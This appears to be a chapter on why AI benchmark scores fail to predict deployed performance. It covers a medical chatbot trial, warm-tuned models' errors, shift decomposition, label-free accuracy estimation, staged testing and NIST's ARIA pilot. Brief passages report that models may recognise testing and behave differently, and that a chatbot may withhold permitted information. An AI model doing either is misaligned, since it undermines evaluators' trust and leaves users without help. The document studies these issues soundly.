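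Six of the seven models date from 2026, but none was among the leading coding models when the study appeared. A stronger agent may be better at using the rest of the code to work out what the user wants.

### People using a medical chatbot

A coding agent can inspect the program for missing details, but a medical chatbot usually has only what the patient types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of how well members of the public use such chatbots. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

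Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

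The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, regardless of which model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies a rate of just under half. Participants using a model were right about the course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

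Participants did not always give the model all the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. An accuracy score can hide such inconsistency. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that a model that declines to answer on one run and answers on the next can score the same as a consistent one.

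More information was lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions.

Two cheaper tests did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 medical exam questions from MedQA that matched the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did best on different scenarios.

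The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. A 2026 model may ask better questions about missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

Better questions alone would not help people choose among the suggestions, but a reply could help by explaining which symptoms distinguish one condition from another, or how sure the model is. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scores whether a reply helps the user check it. They also tested three leading models in 180 conversations, some with an instruction to support such checking. The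 instruction raised one model to the top score for this and had no effect on another, so a developer who replaces the model in a chatbot has to test the instructions again.

### When a better score brings no better outcome

Even an answer that people understand and act on may not improve the outcome. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. With help from a language model, the workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses, and they rated the notes written with its help more highly. But they became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

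In an invented example, a health worker has 100 patients, 20 of whom have malaria, and enough kits to test 30. Without advice, the worker chooses 30 patients, 12 of whom have malaria. On a language model's advice, the worker then replaces ten patients on the list with ten others, but both groups of ten include the same number of malaria cases. A third of the tests go to different people, and the worker may be pleased with the advice, but the tests still reach only 12 of the 20 patients with malaria. A researcher would have to test all 100 patients to discover this.

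The workers' opinion is a proxy for the result that matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar case in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. That experiment predates the models of 2026, so the size and even the direction of the effect may have changed, but it shows why a survey of satisfied users is weak evidence.

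A system can also fail because its accuracy in tests does not carry over to actual use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes the Epic Sepsis Model among 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to practical benefits. This widely used program, which is not a language model, warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal tests, but an outside study found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18% of patients.

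Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring a system's utility:

utility = what a person can achieve after using the system − what the same person could achieve before, or without it

A randomised study can estimate this utility for a group of people by comparing them with a control group. In the experiment with medical chatbots, the utility was negative for naming conditions and close to zero for choosing a course of action, although the models had named conditions well on their own.

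### Similar benchmark scores, different error rates

The *International AI Safety Report*'s example of warm-sounding models comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which shows in more detail how models with similar scores can have different error rates. The researchers took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations and had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten pairs and compared each with its original version.

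The warm and original versions scored similarly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused a similar share of the harmful requests in AdvBench. But the warm versions made more mistakes on four other sets of questions, with average increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. Bengio and colleagues quote a range of 10 to 30 points, which comes from the study's abstract and is higher than these averages.

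The increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| Message to the model | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 6.8 points |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" | 11 points |
| Question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, to check whether retraining itself had made the warm models less reliable. The cold versions were about as reliable as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the drop.

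The researchers found all of these errors with curated questions, so the study doesn't establish Bengio and colleagues' inference that some harms surface only during deployment. It does show that a test of truthfulness can find a problem that a test of general knowledge misses, and that adding a sentence about the user's feelings can reveal more of it. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026 (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026), but the five models date from 2024, so a company that trains a newer model to be friendly may get a different result.

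The other study that Bengio and colleagues cite on this point does concern healthcare use. By their account, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. They don't say how often this happened, so the example doesn't show how far the benchmarks misjudged the risk.

### Assumptions a benchmark can and cannot check

Raman and colleagues argue that health benchmarks mislead mainly because their makers leave two kinds of assumptions unstated. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms fully and in one message. Researchers can check these by comparing the benchmark with a sample of real conversations, and can then improve the benchmark. Outcome assumptions are about what happens beyond the conversation, for example that patients follow the advice or that a health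 worker's good opinion means better care. Researchers can't check these with any set of questions and answers, so they have to observe what people do.

The difference between performance in use and on the benchmark is then roughly the sum of the effects of the assumptions that fail:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σₐ Γₐ

Here R_D(f) is model f's performance in use, R_B(f) is its benchmark performance, and Γₐ is the change caused by dropping assumption a. Raman and colleagues estimated these effects for the experiment with medical chatbots.

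| What they measured | Relevant condition named | Loss | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a complete scenario written by doctors | 95% | | |
| Model's answer to a single message written by a participant | 83% | 12 points | Task: doctors and patients ask alike |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 points | Task: one message is enough |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 30 points | Outcome: the user adopts the model's answer |

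By this estimate, a better benchmark could account for about half of the 61-point gap. The split between the two task assumptions depends on the order in which the researchers drop them, and the figures come from a single experiment. They also come from reanalyzing the same conversations, so they don't independently confirm the original result.

The last 30 points are only partly due to human behaviour. The models often mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones, which a benchmark could penalise. But a benchmark could not show how many patients would then choose correctly, so the two kinds of assumption are still distinct, though less sharply than the table suggests. Raman and colleagues say that real assumptions lie on a spectrum.

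A proposed short form called a BenchmarkCard would accompany every health benchmark and state its assumptions. The benchmark's makers would record who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the information needed, whether the test allows more than one message, whether it treats the model's answer as the final decision, and what outcome it measures. A hospital would then mark which assumptions hold for its own patients. If few do, the hospital would know before buying the model that the score is weak evidence of how well it would work there.

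Raman and colleagues answer the objection that checking assumptions takes too many resources by saying that a few samples from real use are enough to check the task assumptions. So few samples are enough only for large effects. With 50 conversations, the margin of error around an accuracy of 64% is about 13 points, so a hospital would notice a fall from 95% to 64% but could easily miss a loss of five points.

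Another objection is that benchmarks have served machine learning well for decades. Raman and colleagues answer that benchmarks work in fields such as coding, where developers can reproduce the conditions of use on a computer, but not in healthcare, which depends on how patients behave. The results of *RealSWE* weaken this contrast, because coding benchmarks also assume that users describe the task fully. BenchmarkCards might therefore be useful for coding too, but nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated them.

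### What curated tests do well

Realistic data often don't include a correct answer. A log of health questions doesn't usually record what was wrong with the person, and someone who stops writing may have recovered or given up. The experiment with medical chatbots could count mistakes only because doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the answers. The patients were also invented, so bad advice harmed nobody.

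Curated tests also let researchers change one thing at a time. In logs of real coding sessions, short requests may come from different projects than long ones, and their tasks may be easier or harder. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of the request by changing only the description and keeping the benchmark's tasks and tests. The comparison of warm and original models likewise depended on giving both the same questions. Other researchers can also repeat a curated test on later models, whereas live conversations change from month to month.

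Rare and dangerous cases are another reason to write test questions rather than collect them from logs. Suppose one health question in 10,000 describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage. A developer would need about a million logged questions to find 100 such cases, and would still need a confirmed diagnosis for each, whereas three doctors can write a convincing case in an afternoon.

Fixed tests become less useful over time, however. Bengio and colleagues warn that many models may have trained on benchmark questions and can answer them from memory. They add that most developers neither track nor disclose this. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. New wording does not fully prevent memorised answers. The tasks in *RealSWE* still come from public projects, so a model may have seen the correct fix during training even if the request is new.

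## Measuring the gap and finding its causes

Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of the cases in its test set and 17% of the cases people give it after release. Its developer needs to know how much of the difference is real and what caused it, because a fault in the data and a change in the users need different fixes. Often the developer also has to estimate the difference before anyone has labelled any of the cases from after release.

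The gap between test and use is the difference in expected loss:

gap = E_use[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E_test[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ(f(X), Y) is the loss, which measures how bad the model's answer f(X) is when the correct label is Y. E_use and E_test are averages over all the cases that the two distributions could produce. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gap is the difference between the two expected error rates. Unlike effective robustness, the gap is defined without comparing the model to other models.

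### Sampling error

A developer can only measure error on samples, so the difference between two measured error rates is partly due to chance. If the 8% comes from 1,000 test cases and the 17% from 300 labelled cases from use, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 points.

Choosing the model with the lowest measured error biases that measurement downward. If 20 models all have an expected error of 8%, each is measured on 1,000 cases, and their mistakes are independent, the lowest measured error will be about 6.4%. A developer who releases that model and then measures 8% in use will see error rise by 1.6 points even though the data haven't changed. Measuring the chosen model again on fresh test cases removes this part of the gap.

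### Splitting the drop with labels from use

With labels from both sides, a developer can separate a changed mix of cases from a changed relation between input and label. In this invented example, the model is wrong on 5% of easy test cases and 20% of hard ones. The test set has 80% easy cases, which gives the error of 8%. In use, only 50% are easy. If the model still made mistakes at the same rates, its error would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The observed error is 17%, so the drop splits into two equal parts:

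17 − 8 = (12.5 − 8) + (17 − 12.5) = 4.5 + 4.5 points

The changed mix of cases accounts for the first 4.5 points. The other 4.5 arise because the model now makes more mistakes on the same kinds of cases.

The split can depend on which change the developer applies first. Suppose the error in use is 8% on easy cases and 26% on hard ones, which also averages to 17%.

| Mix of cases | With the test's error rates | With the error rates in use |
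|---|---|---|
| Test (80% easy) | 8% | 11.6% |
| Use (50% easy) | 12.5% | 17% |

Changing the mix first attributes 4.5 points to the changed relation. Changing the error rates first attributes only 3.6 points to the relation and 5.4 to the mix. The order would not matter if the error had risen by 4.5 points in both groups.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the error rates on a third, shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the test and in use, the shared density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Writing R_test(x) and R_use(x) for the expected loss on input x in each setting, the gap is the sum of three terms:

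- E_shared[R_test] − E_test[R_test], for familiar cases that are harder and have become more common
- E_shared[R_use − R_test], for the changed relation between input and label
- E_use[R_use] − E_shared[R_use], for cases that were rare or absent in the test

In the example, the shared mix has about 68% easy cases, and the terms are 1.76, 3.95 and 3.29 points.

Real inputs seldom come sorted into easy and hard, so Cai and colleagues find the shared mix by training a dataset classifier, which predicts from the input alone which of the two datasets it came from. If the datasets are equally large, they weight each test case by the predicted probability that it came from use, and each case from use by the predicted probability that it came from the test. Inputs that clearly belong to one dataset then count for little. The difference between the two weighted error rates is the term for the changed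 relation.

They tried this on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1 point.

| Model's data → where it is used | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Rare or new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
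| Mostly people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

Each result suggested a different fix. Adding education to the first model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Adding data on older people raised the second model's accuracy from 66% to 73%. Giving more weight to the older people already in the data was enough to raise the third model's accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues built these shifts themselves and knew what the method should find, so the experiment is a good but easy test of the method.

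The first row also shows that whether a relation appears to have changed depends on what the developer records. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment. If the data has no education column, two people who look identical in it have different chances of a job in the two states. Similarly, the 4.5 unexplained points in the invented example could come from a change of mix within a group, such as a larger share of the hardest cases in the hard group.

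The same method can explain why a repair failed. DANN, the adversarial method that can remove demographic information from X-ray models, can also make a network's internal features look alike in training and in use. On satellite pictures from later years, it did no better than ordinary training. The changed mix of features accounted for about 7.4 points of the ordinary model's drop, and the changed relation between features and labels accounted for none. With DANN, the mix accounted for only 1.7 points, but the relation accounted for 5.3, because features that looked alike in training and in use no longer related to the labels in the same way.

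### Cases the test did not contain

If a kind of case never appears in the test, its error rate is unknown, and reweighting the test results can't reveal it. Suppose that in use, 50% of cases are easy, 40% are hard and 10% are of a new kind, such as scans of children for a model tested on adults. If the error rates on easy and hard cases stay the same, those cases contribute 10.5 percentage points of error. The new cases contribute between 0 and 10 points, so the developer knows only that the total error rate is between 10.5% and 20.5%.

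Labels collected during use resolve this, and the loss on the new cases then counts toward the third term. The method of Cai and colleagues still needs some overlap between the datasets, because it compares error rates on a shared mix of inputs that could have come from both.

### Importance weighting

Labels for the data a model sees in deployment are often late or missing. A bank learns whether a customer defaults only months after its decision. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, describes labels in medicine as often delayed, costly or impractical to get. Several methods therefore use only the labelled test set and unlabelled inputs from deployment.

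Importance weighting counts each test case in proportion to how much more common such cases are in use:

estimated error in use = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], with w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

The sum runs over the n test cases, and 1[…] is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 otherwise. In the example, an easy case has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a hard one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A test set of 1,000 cases contains 40 mistakes on easy cases and 40 on hard ones, so the estimate is (40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 12.5%. This accounts correctly for the changed mix but for none of the other 4.5 points. The uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, since the 1,000 cases now carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

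A dataset classifier can supply the weights for photographs or text, where nobody can write down p(x). If the two datasets are the same size and the classifier estimates a probability π(x) that input x came from use, then w(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x)). For a hard case, π(x) is 71.4%, so the weight is again 2.5.

High classifier accuracy means only that the inputs differ and that few test cases can stand in for those in use. It doesn't measure damage, because a classifier could separate two hospitals' X-rays perfectly by a printed mark in the corner that has no effect on the diagnosis. The classifier is more helpful for finding out what differs. In the census experiment with only young people, it relied most on age.

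*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly weighting can fail when the inputs change for a different reason than the method assumes. The model tested predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one simulation, listeners really became less active. In another, a faulty join between two database tables set recorded activity to zero for half the users, although they were as active as before. A third combined both changes. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

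| Average error of the estimate | Less active listeners | Database fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each current record with a similar old one and keeps the old label, which is right if only the recording has changed. When both changes occurred, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. These figures come from one dataset and one model, but the reason applies to other datasets and models. No recorded activity used to mean that a user was about to leave, but after the fault the user may be an enthusiastic listener.

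Leest and colleagues propose looking at the data pipeline. If the developer sees in a log that the join failed for half the users, they can reproduce that fault in old, labelled data and measure its effect on the score. In experiments with simulated faults, the estimates generally improved when Leest and colleagues treated the two causes separately.

### Estimates from a model's confidence

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy in use is its average confidence on the data it meets in use, which is right only if the model is still calibrated on that data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, instead set a threshold on confidence. They choose it so that, on the labelled test set, the share of answers below the threshold equals the error rate. If the model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 test answers, 80 answers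 fall below the threshold, though these need not be the mistakes. If 150 of 1,000 answers in use fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 15%.

On natural shifts from ImageNet, this estimate was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 6.5 for importance weighting. On satellite images it was off by 2.7 points. Its average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset, when the classes contained new subgroups. An example is a model that learned the class "dog" from some breeds and was tested on others.

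Confidence can also mislead when some classes are rare. Suppose a model calls 900 of 1,000 scans healthy with 95% confidence and is right on 93% of them. It calls the other 100 ill with 70% confidence and is right on 88%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, so the model seems calibrated. Now suppose it calls half the scans ill at another clinic, with the same confidence and accuracy within each group. Its overall accuracy is then 90.5%, but its average confidence is 82.5%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the confidence separately for each class. This correction also makes it possible to estimate measures such as the share of ill patients that a model detects, which matters more than accuracy when almost everyone is healthy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues report that their tool, which combines several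 confidence scores, reduced estimation errors by more than a third on real-world classification tasks.

### Estimates from agreement between models

Anyone can count how often two models give the same answer without knowing the right one. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that this count can replace labels when accuracy on the line holds. They measured the agreement of many pairs of neural networks on the original and the shifted data and plotted one against the other on the probit scale. Where the models' accuracies fell on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope a and intercept b. The agreement line therefore gives an estimate of accuracy in use:

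probit(accuracy in use) ≈ a · probit(accuracy on the test) + b

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a = 0.972 and b = −0.274, which predicts 70.7% accuracy on the new photographs for a network with 80% standard accuracy. The true accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 68.7%.

The next table compares a refined version of this method with the confidence threshold, as Baek and colleagues measured them.

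| Average error of the estimate, in points | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite pictures from later years | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 |

On the last two datasets, neither the accuracies nor the agreements fell on a line. A developer can see that the agreements are scattered without labels and take this as a warning. The confidence threshold provides no such warning. The method needs at least three models, though saved versions from a single training run gave usable estimates. It also works only for neural networks. For random forests and other older models, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line.

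These estimators have done worse in later tests. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in 18 settings with both synthetic and natural shifts. The confidence threshold was off by about 8.5 points on average, importance weighting by 13.8, and the rate of disagreement between two models, without a fitted line, by 14.9. The comparison includes models at different stages of training, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022.

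Their own method blends the model's predictions with those of CLIP, a separate model, and checks how well the model agrees with the blend. Its average error was 6.5 points, the lowest in the comparison, although an older method came close with 6.7. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1. Much of the method's success therefore doesn't depend on CLIP.

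### Identical inputs, opposite labels

Suppose two companies use the same model to sort the same messages into "urgent" and "not urgent", but every message the first company considers urgent, the second considers not urgent, and vice versa. If the model is right 90% of the time at the first company, it is right 10% of the time at the second. Its inputs, answers, confidence and agreement with other models are the same at both. A method that estimates accuracy without labels must therefore give both companies the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them.

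Few companies have exactly opposite rules, but much milder differences cause the same problem. Suppose a model flags everyone with a cough as having flu. In the test data, half the people have flu, and 90% of them cough, compared with 30% of the others. When the model is in use, the share of people who cough falls from 60% to 36%. This drop has at least two possible explanations.

| | Share who cough | Share with flu | Model's error |
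|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Use, if a cough is as strong a sign of flu as before | 36% | 35% | 17% |
| Use, if flu is rarer but its symptoms are the same | 36% | 10% | 28% |

The first explanation is covariate shift and the second is prior probability shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves. They prove that, without restrictions on the model, nobody can determine its accuracy in use unless the assumptions and the available data together fix the probability of each label for each input. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data can't confirm.

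| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The same input has the same label probabilities, and the test contains every kind of case found in use |
| Optimal transport | The recorded inputs changed, but the real outcomes did not |
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated in use |
| Confidence threshold | The share of answers below the old threshold still equals the error rate |
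| Agreement between models | The agreement line and the accuracy line are the same |

The warning from scattered agreements has the same limit, because the second company's agreements would lie on the same neat line as the first company's. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line matches the accuracy line on many datasets. This is a good reason to use the method on similar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the lines will match under a new kind of shift. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an estimator on the records of many earlier models so that it can evaluate new ones. This also assumes that new models lose accuracy in the same ways as the old ones did.

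### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A developer who can't justify one of these assumptions may still know which parts of the process could have changed. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to turn that knowledge into an upper bound on the model's error. The developer draws a causal diagram, as in the work on fairness across hospitals, and marks each variable whose mechanism may differ in the new setting. The method searches all processes that fit the diagram and reproduce the data from the known settings, and reports the highest error the model would have in the new setting under any of them. A result is partially transportable if the known data and the diagram yield such a bound.

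Jalaldoust and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits with misleading colours. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed the link between colour and label to change in any way.

| Training method | Highest possible error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 95% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | about 90% |
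| Invariant risk minimisation | about 65% |
| Training on grey pictures | 25% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first three models could do worse than chance in a new setting, though the diagram doesn't show that they will. In a simulated example, one classifier had errors of 1% and 4% in the two known settings, and another had errors of 3% and 5%. Choosing by accuracy in the known settings would have meant choosing the first, but its worst-case error was 90%, compared with about 5% for the second.

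Such a bound is useful when it is low enough to act on. A hospital that can tolerate a 5% error needs no further estimate if the bound is 5% or lower. But if the developer forgets to mark a changed mechanism on the diagram, the true error can exceed the bound. If the labelling rule may change in any way, as between the two companies, the bound rises to 100% and is no help. The published examples are also small or partly artificial, and drawing a trustworthy diagram for a chatbot's users would be much harder than for coloured digits.

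### What a small labelled sample adds

A few labels can answer a question that no amount of unlabelled data can. If the second company labelled ten randomly chosen messages, those labels would almost certainly reveal the reversed rule. A model that was right 90% of the time would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer of the ten right.

Smaller differences take more labelled cases to detect. In the first example, importance weighting predicted an error of 12.5%, and the true error was 17%. With 100 labelled cases, the margin of error around 17% is more than seven points, so the prediction could still be right. About 270 cases reduce the margin to 4.5 points, just enough to show that the mix of cases doesn't explain the whole drop. They are too few to show whether the rest comes from the easy cases, the hard cases or both. With about 135 of each kind, an error of 8% on easy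 cases is not clearly different from the test's 5%, and 26% on hard cases is not clearly different from the test's 20%.

Even so, a sample far too small to train a new model can help a developer decide what to spend money on. Cai and colleagues designed their method for this situation, where a developer has enough labels from Maryland to evaluate a model but not to train one. If most of the drop comes from a changed relation between the features and the label, reweighting the old data would be wasted effort, and it would be better to pay for a missing column, such as education, or for new labels.

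Developers can get more from a limited labelling budget by choosing which cases to label. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, track slow changes without labels, calculate how uncertain their estimate has become, and use that uncertainty to decide what to label. In their experiments, this worked better than other labelling strategies. As with ImageNet-A, the raw error rate on cases picked this way would reflect the selection, so each case needs a weight that corrects for its chance of being chosen.

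Labels that arrive late are also useful. A bank may not learn until July which of January's borrowers defaulted, and by then its applicants have changed. It can still compare January's actual error with the estimate it made in January without labels. If that estimate was 4.5 points too low, the bank has good reason to distrust its new estimate for July.

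## Testing in stages of increasing realism

Labels from live use can show how much performance differs between testing and use, but by then people have already relied on the system. A developer can look for the gap earlier by testing in stages, each closer to ordinary use than the last. If each stage adds one source of realism, a failure that first appears at a stage is probably related to what that stage added. The developer can also limit how many people the system affects until there is evidence that it is safe.

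### Tracing a failure to its cause

In this invented example, a group of ten hospitals tests a tool that shows nurses which emergency patients need a doctor urgently. Without the tool, nurses miss 12% of urgent patients. Every stage of testing includes enough patients that chance has little effect on the results.

| Stage | What it adds | Urgent patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | | 8% |
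| Silent trial | Live data | 9% |
| One hospital | Nurses who see the advice | 15% |
| All ten hospitals | Other patients and staff | 16% |

The tool does almost as well on live data as on past records. The miss rate rises by six percentage points once nurses see the advice, so the group should study how nurses respond. Perhaps they dismiss some correct warnings and stop checking patients the tool labels non-urgent. If the first hospital treats 1,000 urgent patients during its stage, the tool causes 30 more misses than nurses working alone. Starting in all ten hospitals, with 10,000 urgent patients, would have caused about 400 extra misses.

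Suppose the group skips the silent trial. Misses rise from 8% to 15%, and either the live data or the nurses could be the cause. Engineers might spend months on the data feed, which accounts for only one of the seven percentage points. The two changes could also cancel out. If a faulty feed made the tool miss 14% of urgent patients, and nurses caught enough of them to bring the figure back to 8%, the group would see no change and would not know that safety now depended on nurses having time to check.

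Two stages can differ in more ways than the plan lists. For example, if the silent trial takes place in summer and the nurses start using the tool in winter, the mix of illnesses also changes. The group can avoid this by giving the tool to half the nurses and running it silently for the other half during the same weeks.

A new failure can also come from an old fault that did not matter before. Warnings that arrive five minutes late do no harm in a silent trial, because nobody is waiting for them. The delay first causes harm when nurses use the tool, although the fault was already in the software.

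### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the ARIA pilot, in which NIST, the US standards institute, compared three levels of testing. Five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications. The pilot had three scenarios: TV Spoilers, where the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot; Meal Planner, where it had to respect the user's diet; and Pathfinder, where it had to give correct travel information.

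NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) gives each level its own purpose:

- Model testing checks the application's claimed abilities, using a fixed list of prompts.
- Red teaming looks for ways to make the application break its rules.
- Field testing examines how people use the application when they are not attacking it.

The subjects were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, such as a plot twist in place of private or hazardous information. People could therefore attack the applications safely, but an application that protects plot twists might not protect medical records equally well.

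Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST turned the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 and combined them in a "measurement tree", a method that *Branching Out* (2025) explains. The answers to single questions combine into one score for the annotators and one for the testers, then into a score for each level of testing, and then into an overall score. In the three examples that NIST (2025) published, the overall score equals the highest of the three level scores, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

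| Risk score (higher is worse) | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns describe different applications doing different tasks, so they don't show which application is best. The testing level that gave the worst score was different in each column. Application A would have looked almost free of risk if it had only been through model testing. Field testing alone would have missed most of the trouble that application C had with the fixed prompts. One of those prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease.

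Application B scored worst in field testing because testers rated its information only at the middle of the scale for helpfulness and completeness, although they reported no spoilers. The application may have avoided spoilers partly by giving less information than it could have. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a failure.

Scores differ between levels partly because the questions differ. Annotators answered the same five questions about risk and usefulness at every level. On those five alone, application B averages 2.3 in model testing, 3.7 in red teaming and 2.9 in field testing, so red teaming becomes its worst level. Application A still does worst in red teaming, and application C in model testing.

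The pilot can't show what caused these differences, because several things change from one level to the next, including who writes the prompts, what they want and how long they continue. The samples are also small. The fixed list had only three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner, and *Branching Out* reports 19 field testers. It doesn't rank the models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also didn't decide which questions would count towards the score until after the testing, and says it may decide this beforehand in future.

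Even the field tests were partly artificial, and NIST describes their setting as "pseudo-real world conditions". Testers could choose the details, but their instructions began "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel". The questionnaire asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which is weaker evidence than whether they cooked it. Someone with a nut allergy who is about to eat the meal has more reason to notice a wrong ingredient than a tester who may never cook it.

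### Silent trials in hospitals

In medicine, a system is usually tested on past records and then in a silent trial before it goes into live use. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial as one in which the system runs on live cases in the place where the hospital plans to use it, but clinicians don't see its output. Nobody changes the system during the trial.

Such a trial can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on past records. For example, a laboratory result may appear in every past record but, in live use, arrive hours after the model must make its prediction. The trial can also show whether the hospital's software finds the right patients and returns each prediction in time for a decision.

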